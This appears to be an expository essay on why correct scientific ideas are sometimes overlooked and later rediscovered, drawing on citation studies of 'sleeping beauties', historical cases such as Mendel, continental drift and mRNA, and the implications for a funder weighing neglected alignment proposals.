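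A late awakening of this kind doesn't show that the original readers made a mistake. The paper with the second-highest score, by William Hummers and Richard Offeman, described a way to make graphite oxide in 1958 and awakened in 2007. By then many laboratories were working on graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms that researchers can make from graphite oxide. Chemists in 1958 could not have foreseen that work. By the definition used here, the paper was right but not necessarily neglected at the time. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent's idea of premature discovery covers some similar cases.

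### Very rare, or not exceptional?

Glänzel and Garfield call delayed recognition a myth, while Ke and colleagues write that sleeping beauties are "far from exceptional". The Works in Progress article *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* also describes them as more common than one might expect. These claims need not conflict, because they answer different questions.

Ke and colleagues mean that the extreme cases lie on the same continuous scale as ordinary papers. Such cases can still be very rare, as very tall people are. Van Raan had already described the distribution as continuous in 2004.

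B also reflects the shape of a paper's citation history more than how much recognition it finally got. In Ke and colleagues' data, a score of 33.21 was enough to put a paper in the top 1 per cent. The invented paper above would qualify with its score of 40, despite having only ten citations in total, but it would fail van Raan's tests unless more citations followed.

The two kinds of study also start from different sets of papers. Ke and colleagues used a database of 35,174,034 papers but analysed only those with at least one citation, which left out nearly 13 million, or 36 per cent. This was sensible, because an uncited paper has no citation peak to measure. But the chance that an ignored paper will be recognised has to be calculated with uncited papers included, so van Raan's rates are the right ones to use for that.

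Van Raan estimated in 2004 that 100 to 1,000 of the million or so papers published each year are milder sleeping beauties. A journalist looking for good stories will therefore find plenty, even though an ignored paper picked at random is almost certainly not a sleeping beauty.

Many researchers now use the term "sleeping beauty" loosely. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) applies B to the statistics literature, and its examples include the 1996 paper on the lasso, a method for choosing which variables to keep in a statistical model. The lasso is now a standard tool, but the paper's slow start lasted only a few years.

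Garfield's 1980 essay on delayed recognition is a borderline case of it. Excluding Garfield's own citations, Mir and Ausloos found ten citations in the essay's first 25 years and 20 between 2007 and 2010, and they call it a clear sleeping beauty. But it fails the test Garfield set in 1990, partly because that test includes self-citations and Garfield cited the essay often. Its 20 citations in four years are also one short of van Raan's 2004 minimum for an awakening.

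### Why the rate of awakening is not a base rate

The figures of 1 in 820 and 1 in 3,100 measure how often papers become well cited, not how often they are right, which limits their use as a funder's base rate for ignored ideas. Researchers cite some papers to criticise them and others out of habit, so late citations don't show that a paper was right, and a right paper may never receive them.

Sometimes an idea gains recognition but the paper that introduced it does not. In 1923 J. C. Mottram and W. Cramer published evidence for a hormone from the testes that acts on the pituitary gland, later named inhibin. Some attempts to repeat the early experiments failed, interest faded, and from about 1940 to 1965 researchers largely denied that inhibin existed. Evidence for it then accumulated, and by the late 1970s the field was growing quickly. Garfield found that citations to a 1932 paper on the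 hormone rose with the new interest, but citations to the 1923 paper hardly changed. A count of papers whose citations rose after years of neglect would therefore miss the 1923 paper, even though its main idea had become an active field of research.

A paper with few citations may still be widely known. In 1951 the biophysicist Thomas Anderson published a way of drying specimens for the electron microscope without distorting their shape. He later recalled that "everyone knew about it" from the pictures shown at meetings, but microscopists were slow to adopt it until scanning electron microscopes became practical in the late 1960s. Other papers look ignored only because someone counted their citations in only one index. A 1980 article on statistical models for psychologists, which Glänzel and colleagues examined in detail, had 13 citations in the science index by 1984. Researchers had cited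 it often in the social science index since 1981, and it had more than 2,000 citations there by 2000.

The right papers that never awaken are a bigger problem, because nobody can count them. About 122 of every 100,000 medical papers with a slow start will awaken. If all 122 are right, which is a generous assumption, and half of all right papers eventually awaken, then 244 of the 100,000 are right, or about 0.24 per cent. If only one right paper in ten awakens, 1,220 are right, or 1.2 per cent, which is close to the 1 per cent in the funder's invented pool. If one in a hundred awakens, the share is about 12 per cent. All three shares are consistent with the same citation record. If awakened papers are right, the rate of awakening gives a minimum for the base rate, but no useful maximum.

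Applying any of this to alignment proposals also requires allowing for the differences between journal papers and forum posts. Editors and reviewers have usually approved a journal paper, while almost anyone can write a post, which suggests that a smaller share of ignored posts contain right ideas. But later researchers can still find a journal paper through indexes, whereas a post that drops off the front page may have had hardly any competent readers. A right idea in a post may therefore be less likely to be recognised later than one in a journal, so a low rate of later recognition would be even weaker evidence about the quality of ideas on a forum.

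The timescales also differ. Van Raan's sleeping beauties went unrecognised for five or ten years, and some papers at the top of Ke and colleagues' list went unrecognised for most of a century. An alignment method that depends on how current models work might be useless by the time anyone rediscovered it.

### Can anyone predict an awakening?

If funders could recognise sleeping beauties early, they could look for them and ignore the rest. In 1980 Garfield reported that the sociologist Stephen Cole thought this was impossible. Researchers have since found several signs associated with delayed recognition, though most are weak or appear late.

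One of these signs is present when a paper comes out. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (Kedrick, Yang and colleagues, 2025) maps scientific concepts from more than 34 million papers, linking two concepts when a paper first mentions both. Sometimes a new link closes a chain of existing links into a ring with no links across it, and the study calls the empty middle a knowledge gap. In 1994, for example, the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a problem about finding routes through a network. Earlier papers had linked DNA computing to such problems only through DNA sequencing, image processing and electronic logic circuits. Adleman's paper linked the two directly, opening a knowledge gap, and about two years later another paper filled it by linking DNA computing to logic circuits.

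Fewer than 1 per cent of papers opened a gap. On average, these papers received fewer citations than others in their first five years but more over twenty, and they had higher beauty coefficients. Their odds of reaching the most-cited 1 per cent for their field and year were 1.57 times those of papers that linked no new concepts. The tendency is real but small. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 1.57 would raise a proposal's chance from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

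Novelty in general is a less dependable sign. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, analysed 41 million papers and separated novel papers, which cite unusual combinations of journals, from disruptive ones, which later researchers cite in place of earlier work. The novel papers attracted attention immediately, while the disruptive ones had more lasting influence. However, Kedrick and colleagues cite earlier research in which papers with unusual combinations got fewer citations at first. Funders can't use disruption to judge a paper that is still being ignored, because it is calculated from later citations.

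Other researchers look for patterns in the citations themselves. In *Identifying Potential Sleeping Beauties Based on Dynamic Time Warping Algorithm*, Hu, Chen and Cui compare the shapes of papers' citation curves, even when one is stretched over a longer time. This could help detect an awakening in its early stages. Before that, a paper with no citations for five years has the same curve whether or not it will awaken.

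Patents sometimes cite a neglected paper before other papers do. In 2001 two battery researchers, Lu and Dahn, described the structure of a metal oxide for sodium-ion batteries. *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?* (van Raan and Winnink, 2017) reports that no paper cited theirs for ten years, but a patent did after seven. Such cases are uncommon. Of the 5,247 medical papers that gained recognition after five years of neglect, patents had cited only 6 per cent during the neglect. How much a patent citation should raise one's hopes for a paper also depends on how often patents cite papers that are never recognised.

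Sleeping beauties persist despite better access to the literature. In physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science, their number relative to all papers stopped rising around 1998 but did not fall away afterwards. Van Raan and Winnink think easier access probably explains why the rise stopped. In medicine, the relative number in 2007 was about the same as 20 years earlier. These data end before researchers began to search the literature with language models, which may be better at connecting an old paper with a new problem in another field.

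Citation curves also cannot replace an expert's reading of the paper. *Delayed recognition* (Rousseau, 2018) describes a case where an expert noticed delayed recognition several years before citation analysis could have found it. This is only one case, and a fair test would have to include papers that experts expected to gain recognition but that never did.

Any method of prediction also has to overcome the low rate of awakening. In the medical data, about 816 papers stayed quiet for every one that awoke. Suppose a test, like the funder's screen, picks 80 per cent of future sleeping beauties and 20 per cent of other papers. The odds that a paper it picks will awaken are then 4:816, a chance of about 1 in 205. For even odds, the test would have to pick sleeping beauties at 816 times the rate at which it picks other papers. In many cases, prediction would also require foreseeing that another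 discipline will come to need the paper, which is partly a forecast about which topics will grow.

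## Why research communities overlook ideas that turn out right

Citation counts show that a few ignored papers later prove useful, but not why their first readers ignored them. The reason matters to the funder with 1,000 proposals that nobody has engaged with, because a lack of response is evidence against a proposal only if competent readers saw it and decided on its merits whether to respond. Researchers who study science have described several obstacles that can prevent this, and different obstacles hide different kinds of correct ideas.

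### Discoveries that nobody can build on

In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues reported that DNA carries hereditary information. They had added DNA from a virulent strain of pneumonia bacteria to a harmless strain, and some of the harmless bacteria regained the capsule that protects the virulent ones from the body's defences. Geneticists made little use of the result for eight years. Gunther Stent, in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), explained the delay by calling the discovery premature, meaning that no series of simple logical steps connected its implications to generally accepted knowledge.

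Chemists of the time believed that DNA repeated the same four units in the same order. A molecule like that could not carry a message, so most geneticists expected to find the genes in proteins. Stent looked at 20 essays from a 1950 symposium on the first half-century of genetics and found only one that gave Avery's result more than a passing mention. Its author doubted that the DNA was pure. By then Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ between species, which meant that DNA could vary. In 1952, Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that a virus infecting a bacterium sends in most of its DNA and leaves most of its protein outside. Biologists could now make sense of this finding, and they changed their minds within months.

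Michael Polanyi's theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces was overlooked for longer. Polanyi published it between 1914 and 1916 with strong experimental support, but it seemed to conflict with what physicists had just learned about electrical forces, and leading authorities thought it ridiculous. In the 1930s quantum mechanics supplied a kind of force that would fit the theory, but scientists rediscovered it only in the 1950s. Prematurity can account for the first part of the delay but not the last 20 years or so, when people had stopped looking at the theory.

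Some of Stent's contemporaries disputed his account of the Avery case. Pirie (1972), in *Avery in Retrospect*, thought the references cited by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the historian Robert Olby were enough to show that many biologists quickly saw the significance of the work. But Stent had claimed only that geneticists could do little with the work, not that it went unnoticed. That claim is weaker and harder to check, because it depends on what geneticists might have done if they had tried.

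A more general objection is that people can call a discovery premature only once they know it was right. *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (Hook, 2002), a collection of papers on Stent's idea, begins with the question of why scientists reject some discoveries that later prove valid. That question leaves out ideas that were rejected and stayed rejected. Stent had tried to meet the objection in 1972 by naming two claims that were premature at the time: extrasensory perception, and psychologists' reports that an untrained animal could acquire a memory from an extract of a trained animal's tissue. He thought neurophysiologists had good reason not to check the memory experiments, since nothing known about the brain could explain such a result even if it was true.

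More than 50 years later, neither claim has become accepted knowledge. So it is possible to identify a premature claim without hindsight, but that is no reason to think it is right, because many false claims also lack any connection to what is known. Stent's definition is more useful for working out what would have to change before anyone could assess the idea. Chargaff's measurements provided that change for Avery's idea.

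### Resistance, and the name on the paper

Scientists sometimes understand a new idea well enough but still oppose it. The sociologist Bernard Barber complained in 1961 that scholars had studied religious and ideological resistance to discoveries far more closely than resistance by scientists. He traced scientists' resistance to their existing theories, their preferences about method (such as a distrust of mathematics) and their religious beliefs. He also identified social causes: an author's low standing, specialists' suspicion of outsiders, rivalry between schools and the conservatism of older scientists.

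Resistance of this kind mostly leads readers to overlook ideas that contradict their beliefs or use methods they distrust. Barber's evidence consists of historical anecdotes, nearly all about ideas that were eventually accepted, and at least one item on the list has done badly in later tests. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) note in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that tests have found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than newcomers.

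Polanyi defended resistance to new ideas, though he had more reason than most to resent it. Scientists need a shared view of how nature works to do research together, so Polanyi thought they must presume that evidence against this view is wrong, even when they cannot explain it away. Most such evidence turns out to be wrong, so the presumption saves a great deal of time, but it occasionally leads scientists to reject a good theory.

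There is a better case that scientists judge ideas by their author's standing. Barber describes how the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from it, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. In 1968, Robert Merton named the wider pattern the *Matthew effect*, after the verse in Matthew's gospel that promises more to those who already have. He drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who described getting too much of the credit for joint work. Scientists also read well-known authors first, so they overlook right ideas by unknown authors.

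In an experiment published in 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues tested how an author's name affects peer review. They sent reviewers a finance paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known colleague, Sabiou Inoua. When only Smith's name appeared, 23 per cent of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent when no name appeared and 65 per cent when only Inoua's did. The paper was the same each time, so the differences came from the name, though the experiment doesn't show which group judged the paper correctly.

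### Unusual combinations

An idea may also be overlooked because it combines things that readers don't expect to see together. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, measured such combinations in 1,056,936 research articles from 2001. They counted an article as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs with little in common.

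Wang and colleagues found that novel papers tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected and were less likely to be among the most-cited papers over a short period. They also found that, over a longer period, the odds of a highly novel paper reaching the most-cited 1 per cent of its field and year were 40 per cent higher than for a comparable paper with no new combinations. Evaluators who count only a few years of citations will therefore tend to undervalue novel work. However, Li and colleagues found that novel work attracted attention immediately, so the delay may depend on the measure or the sample.

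Highly novel papers have a small advantage, as do papers that open knowledge gaps. If 1 per cent of ordinary papers become big hits, about 1.4 per cent of highly novel ones do.

In *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026), Biliotti, Riccaboni and colleagues asked whether the penalty for crossing disciplinary boundaries depends on the author's gender. They analysed 261,452 solo-authored papers by US scholars from 2000 to 2023, inferring gender from authors' names. Women more often combined sources from distant disciplines, while men more often combined concepts in new ways within a field. Women's papers appeared in less prestigious journals than equally surprising papers by men, although the gap narrowed for the most surprising work.

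The study's title says science undervalues "the boundary-crossing work women produce", which is stronger than some of its results. The journal gap was almost as large for new combinations of concepts within a field as for combinations across fields. Biliotti and colleagues also measured whether later papers kept crediting the original paper or only the work that came after it. Among solo papers, women received significantly less of this credit than men for within-field novelty, but the difference for cross-field novelty was not significant. In team papers, a larger share of women was associated with less credit for both. Unusual combinations of sources reduced this credit for men and women alike. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that boundary-crossing work goes uncredited, but more mixed evidence that this happens to women in particular.

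### In the shadow of an eminent scientist

Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. To test this, Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They compared the 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had worked to 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. If the two groups had been developing in the same way before the death, a difference that appeared afterward was probably due to it.

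The number of papers by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Papers by non-collaborators that went on to rank in the most-cited 1 per cent increased by about 38 per cent, and their least-cited papers did not increase. Most of the authors behind the growth were newcomers to the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on literature from outside it.

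Few of the 452 stars were in a position to block outsiders. In the five years before they died, only three sat on the panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, and three others edited journals. After a star's death, the number of papers by outsiders rose by about 13 per cent where the star had been cited more than the median and 4 per cent where the star had been cited less. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had mostly stayed away by choice, because they did not want to challenge a leading figure. There is weaker evidence that a star's collaborators in influential positions kept newcomers out.

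The newcomers did not publish more overall. They moved from other topics, so science may have lost something elsewhere, and their work did not generally overturn what the star had believed. But if deterrence is the main cause of neglect, nobody has proposed the right ideas it keeps out. The funder cannot find them by reading the 1,000 proposals more carefully, and might do better to invite people from other fields to apply.

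### Too many papers

Good ideas can also be overlooked when nobody opposes them. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects and argue that publishing too many papers can slow a field's progress. Overloaded readers make sense of new papers by relating them to famous ones, so they overlook work that doesn't fit. New ideas also compete with one another, which Chu and Evans compare to grains falling on a pile of sand. If grains fall one at a time, a single grain can set off a slide across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with each other and none gets far.

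Citation patterns fit this account. In electrical engineering, the less-cited half of papers received 43.7 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, but only a little over 20 per cent when it published 100,000. Across subjects, Chu and Evans estimate that a successful paper typically took nine years to reach the most-cited 0.1 per cent in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in a field with 100,000. A paper in a very large field tends to become famous almost at once or not at all, which is bad for right ideas that need time to gain readers.

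Field size may not be the cause. Chu and Evans acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that a young field may try many directions and then settle on a productive one, and that it will usually have grown by then. They still found an effect of size after allowing for time, but could not rule out other explanations.

### Questions without data or money

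Some right answers are missing because nobody funded the research needed to find them. In 2010 Scott Frickel, David Hess and colleagues described *undone science*, meaning research that goes unfunded or unfinished although social movements or other civic groups think it is worth doing. In one of their cases, people living near petrochemical plants in the United States took their own air samples when the smell was bad, because regulators relied on long-term averages that can hide short bursts of pollution. Companies had little reason to pay for such measurements. The evidence for undone science comes mainly from cases like this one, where somebody had already noticed the gap, so we can infer little from it about how many such gaps hide an important result.

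Useful ideas can be overlooked too. Van Raan found that more than half of the sleeping beauties (papers that go largely unnoticed for years before attracting many citations) in physics, chemistry and engineering were application-oriented.

Career pressure can leave questions unstudied even when no one wants to avoid the answer. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, points out that only about 19 per cent of UKRI grant applications succeed and that universities judge researchers by their publications and grants. Scientists respond by choosing safe projects that reliably produce papers. Requarth worries that AI tools will strengthen this habit, because they need large datasets and some of the most important questions have little data.

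The main evidence comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which Nature published in 2026. They used a language model to find 310,957 papers that applied AI among 41.3 million in six natural sciences. They then mapped the papers, placing similar ones close together, and measured how much of the map a sample covered. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less of the map than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people work on the same popular topic without reading one another's papers. Data availability seemed to explain the clustering better than a topic's popularity or funding did.

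Hao and colleagues' comparison doesn't support their claim that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 4.63 per cent. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so even if they cluster more than other papers, science as a whole may still cover as wide a range of topics as before. Most of the data also predate large language models, and the study could not fully establish cause and effect.

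Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) reach a more favourable result in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* Among over a million publications, those that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, a measure that combines novelty with citations. AI papers attract many citations anyway, so their popularity may explain part of the difference. The two findings are compatible, since each paper can combine existing knowledge in a new way while the papers together crowd into the same few areas. Researchers who applied existing AI models mostly produced new combinations of old knowledge, while those who adapted the models to their own problem more often introduced new terms and concepts.

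Ding and colleagues cite a finding that may matter more to funders. Applications to the National Institutes of Health written with AI help were more likely to win funding but resembled earlier research more closely. If this holds elsewhere, unusual proposals will face more competition from polished, conventional ones.

### Continental drift

Two cases show how several of these obstacles can combine. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. He pointed to the matching coastlines of Africa and South America, similar rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, and traces of ancient glaciers in places that are now warm.

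Wegener's theory of continental drift received plenty of attention. His book went through four editions, and in 1926 American petroleum geologists held a symposium on the theory in New York, where most speakers were hostile. Arthur Holmes in Britain and Alexander du Toit in South Africa supported it. Some critics pointed out that Wegener was an outsider to geology, but they also had a good scientific objection. Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed continents through the ocean floor, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also relied on measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving west by many metres a year, when it actually moves only centimetres a year.

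Jeffreys was right about the forces, and continents do not plough through the ocean floor, so geologists in the 1920s had good grounds for not accepting continental drift, but weaker grounds for dropping it. Many of them explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk, even though continental rock is lighter than the rock beneath it and should not sink. Geologists had also accepted ice ages long before anyone could explain them. The fossils and rocks justified *pursuit* (more effort to find out whether the continents had moved), as distinct from acceptance.

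Evidence that nobody could have collected in Wegener's lifetime settled the question. After the Second World War, researchers towing magnetometers behind ships found stripes of alternating magnetism on the ocean floor. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained the stripes as new rock that had formed at mid-ocean ridges, recorded the direction of the Earth's magnetic field and spread outwards. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had sent the same explanation to two journals that year, and both rejected it. That mistake deprived Morley of a good deal of credit but delayed geology very little, because Vine and Matthews published within months.

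### Messenger RNA

The biochemist Katalin Karikó spent the 1990s at the University of Pennsylvania trying to turn messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making proteins, into a medicine. Grant reviewers repeatedly turned the work down, and in 1995 the university demoted her. In 2005 Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman reported that swapping one of mRNA's building blocks for a slightly altered version stopped the mRNA from provoking immune cells. Karikó says Nature rejected the paper as incremental. It drew little notice when the journal Immunity published it. The most widely used mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 later included their modification, and the two shared a Nobel Prize in 2023.

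Reviewers resisted the grant applications, while the 2005 paper was closer to being ignored. The reviewers' best reasons in the 1990s were that mRNA breaks down quickly and causes inflammation, and that nobody had a good way of getting it into the right cells. The inflammation was a real problem that took Karikó and Weissman years to solve. A reviewer in 1995 could reasonably have doubted that mRNA would ever be a medicine. But researchers had shown in 1990 that mice make the encoded protein when mRNA is injected into their muscle, so a small grant to work on the obstacles would have been a sensible bet.

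After 2005 there was less reason to neglect the idea, because the main objection had an answer, at least in cells, though delivery was still unsolved. Some specialists noticed. Moderna was founded in 2010 to develop modified mRNA, BioNTech hired Karikó in 2013, and both companies obtained rights to the modification. Their rival CureVac used unmodified mRNA, and its COVID-19 vaccine was only about 48 per cent effective in its main trial, compared with around 95 per cent for Moderna's and BioNTech's. Differences in dose and circulating variants may explain some of the gap.

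Status and stubborn reviewers, two common explanations for Karikó's story, probably both played a part. But other scientists lost their grants in 1995 too, and nobody has counted how many of their projects would have worked.

### Which explanations an outsider can check

An author whose proposal has had no response can blame any of these obstacles. In the well-read field described earlier, silence lowered a proposal's chance of being right from 1 per cent to 0.34 per cent. If the author can show that no competent reader saw the proposal, the silence is not evidence against it, and the chance returns to 1 per cent. It goes no higher, because the obstacle explains the silence but is not evidence for the idea.

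To do better than that, the funder needs an explanation that gives them something new to check, and some explanations do this much more than others.

| Explanation for the silence | What an outsider can check | How often wrong ideas share it |
|---|---|---|
| The test needed an instrument or data that did not exist | Whether it exists now, and what it shows | Often, but the test can now tell them apart |
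| The idea appeared in the wrong field's venue | Where it appeared, who has cited it, and what a specialist from the right field thinks | Often, but a specialist can now judge them |
| It did not connect to accepted knowledge | Which link was missing, and whether anyone has since supplied it | Very often |
| Nobody had a reason to pay for the work | Who funds the area, and who would dislike the answer | Often |
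| Too many other papers came out | How many there were | As often as right ideas |
| The author was unknown | The author's record | Nearly as often as right ideas |
| Reviewers were biased, or a leading figure stood in the way | Very little, in a single case | Any author can say so |

The funder can act on the first two rows. An alignment proposal from 2018 may have needed a model that could criticise a long argument, which no model could then do. Current models can, so the funder can run the test, and the result will change the odds that the proposal is right, which the author's complaint of neglect cannot do. If a proposal about monitoring AI systems appeared in an accounting journal, the funder can find a reader who knows about monitoring.

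The funder, by contrast, can learn almost nothing from an author's obscurity, even though the bias against unknown authors is real. If unknown authors wrote 9 of the 10 right proposals in the pool and 891 of the 990 wrong ones, they wrote 90% of each group, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Bias is even harder to use as evidence. For *Challenging dominant physics paradigms*, researchers contacted dozens of well-qualified scientists who reject established theories in physics and asked how they try to overcome resistance. Many publish in alternative journals, attend conferences for dissenting views or pay for the work themselves. One of them may be right, but the others can truthfully describe the same difficulties.

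## Rediscovery and forgotten results

A right idea that a funder turns down isn't necessarily lost, because someone else may have it later. Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished when he died in 1810, and others made them again. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on Robert Merton, gives this as one of Merton's examples of *multiples*, discoveries that two or more people make independently. In 1961 Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that only one person seems to have made. Brooke, a historian of science, picks out one of the better arguments for this: scientists worry so much about being first that they must expect others to be close behind.

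If Merton is right, missing a right idea only delays it until somebody finds it again. But in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) pointed out that lists of multiple discoveries record the people who solved a problem, and nobody knows how many others tried and failed. He warned that a discovery that looked inevitable with many people working on it might not happen if funders, hoping to avoid duplication, paid for only one project.

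### How often someone else has the idea

Lists of multiples also leave out every discovery that nobody repeated, so they can't show how common repetition is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* instead uses studies of whole populations of projects. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the scientists were halfway through their projects on average, somebody else gets the result first in about 2.5 per cent of projects. In structural biology, where researchers register their protein models before publication, more than one team had worked on 2.9 per cent of proteins.

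Clancy then asks what happens if a researcher drops an idea. Let p be the chance that somebody else publishes it in any given year. Then

chance that nobody has published it after n years = (1 − p)ⁿ

If an abandoned idea has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of being published each year, it has a 54 to 67 per cent chance of remaining unpublished after 20 years. A case from the Cold War provides some support for this. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in the United States who might know how to solve it. It turned out that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

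The calculation treats all ideas alike, but Clancy concludes that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that people already expect to be important and uncommon for the rest. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) provides evidence of this unevenness. Merton's model was a Poisson distribution, the pattern to expect when many people each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery. Li, Lin and Wu found that a few discoveries have far more finders than this model allows, both in Merton's own list of 264 multiples and in a later list of 1,434.

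They also conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, which is harder to accept. Their largest test uses a loose standard, counting papers as versions of one breakthrough if they displaced the same earlier paper. They describe Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as an independent proposal of the double helix, although James Watson and Francis Crick had relied on Franklin's data for theirs.

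### When a delay is expensive

For most research, a delay of a few years means a few years without the benefit. A deadline can turn the same delay into a total loss. Suppose a company will deploy an AI system in three years, and one of the funder's 1,000 proposals contains a method that would reveal a dangerous fault in it. If the funder rejects the proposal and the chance of rediscovery is 3 per cent a year, somebody else will publish the method in time with a probability of only 9 per cent. At 30 per cent a year, the probability is 66 per cent. (The 30 per cent is invented, to stand for a problem that many people are working on.)

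Delay matters most when the method has to be ready before a particular system is in use, when the harm would be hard to undo, and when few other people are working on the problem. It matters least when the method can't be used yet, for instance because it needs a more capable model.

Merton thought duplicated work had another benefit. A published discovery can get lost among other papers, and a second or third version makes it more likely that somebody will notice it.

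### What Mendel's readers saw

Mendel's work on peas is the standard example of a discovery that scientists lost and had to make again. He crossed plants that differed in a single trait, such as seed colour. The hybrids all resembled one parent, but in the next generation the other parent's trait reappeared in about a quarter of the plants. He explained the ratio by supposing that each of a hybrid's germ cells carries the element for one version of the trait or the other, never a blend.

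Brannigan (1979), in *The Reification of Mendel*, disputes that contemporaries ignored Mendel's work on peas. A newspaper in Brünn, where Mendel lectured in 1865, reported the audience's "enthusiastic interest". The journal that printed the lectures went to 138 international addresses. Wilhelm Focke's 1881 book on plant hybrids cited the pea paper 15 times, and a student in St Petersburg seems to have understood its central idea in 1874.

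Most of these readers, however, wanted to know whether crossing plants could produce new species, and Brannigan argues that Mendel was asking the same thing. Read that way, the paper confirmed what breeders already knew, that hybrids tend to revert to the parental forms. Focke mentioned the ratios only as something Mendel "believed that he found". So people knew of the paper in the decades after 1866, but they did not use the ratios or Mendel's explanation for them.

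By 1900 Darwin's account of heredity was failing, and several biologists were looking for separate units of inheritance. Hugo de Vries published Mendel's ratios that spring without mentioning him. Carl Correns, who had been getting the same results, received de Vries's paper on 21 April and finished his own by the following evening. He named the finding after Mendel, which made clear that de Vries had not been first either. In England, William Bateson used Mendel's paper to argue that evolution proceeds in jumps, against statisticians who thought it gradual. Mendel had not written it to make that case, and biologists later showed that his theory is compatible with gradual change. The statistician Ronald Fisher remarked that "each generation found in Mendel's paper only what it expected to find".

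Moore, in *The "Rediscovery" of Mendel's Work*, goes further and says that Mendel's paper announced no major findings. That is too strong, since geneticists built their field on its ratios and explanation, whatever Mendel wanted them for. Batisteti reports that Michael MacRoberts objected to Brannigan's conclusion and thought the early citations supported the opposite. The citations are weak evidence of influence, because three of the references Brannigan lists were copied from Focke, and one of the copyists had not read Mendel.

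Brannigan's version is less comforting to a funder than the legend, because competent readers may understand a proposal and still miss its value when it answers a question that nobody is asking yet.

### Backpropagation

Machine learning has a similar case in *backpropagation*, a method used to train neural networks. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight. Training requires knowing how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. Backpropagation calculates this for all the weights in a single pass from the output back to the input, applying the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time. Varying the weights one by one would take a separate run for each, and large networks have billions of weights.

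Engineers had the core of backpropagation by the early 1960s, when Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson and Stuart Dreyfus used backward calculations to find the best flight paths and other control strategies. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa described a general version for computer programs in a Finnish-language master's thesis that did not discuss neural networks. Paul Werbos developed a related method in a 1974 Harvard thesis and published its application to neural networks in 1982. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published versions in 1985. The method became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in Nature that networks trained with it develop useful internal representations of their input.

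Researchers still argue about who deserves credit for backpropagation. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, has long maintained that Linnainmaa does and that later authors failed to cite their predecessors. Hinton has agreed that other people invented the method first, and says that Rumelhart arrived at it independently. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the discovery. Linnainmaa has the best claim to the general algorithm and Werbos to its use in neural networks, while the 1986 paper persuaded people that it was worth using.

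Sixteen years passed between Linnainmaa's thesis and the Nature paper, but the delay may have done less harm than its length suggests. Computers in the 1970s were too slow to train large networks, and no deep network clearly beat other methods in a major image-recognition contest until 2012. Someone was also likely to rediscover the method, because it follows from the chain rule, which every engineer learns.

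The branching process has an even longer record of reinvention. It describes a population in which each member leaves a random number of offspring. *Re-inventing Willis* traces the idea to the 1840s and lists six later rediscoveries, the last in the 1940s. The rediscoverers included people studying surnames, genes, polymers and nuclear chain reactions, who had little reason to read one another's journals.

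### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

When researchers in different fields don't read one another's work, a result may go undiscovered even though all its parts are in print. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this *undiscovered public knowledge*. His example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels close in the cold and the fingers turn white and numb.

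One group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less constricted. Another group reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have viscous blood, platelets that clump easily and vessels that constrict too readily. The two groups hardly cited each other. Swanson combined their findings and reasoned that fish oil (A) affects the blood and its vessels (B), and these affect Raynaud's (C), so fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

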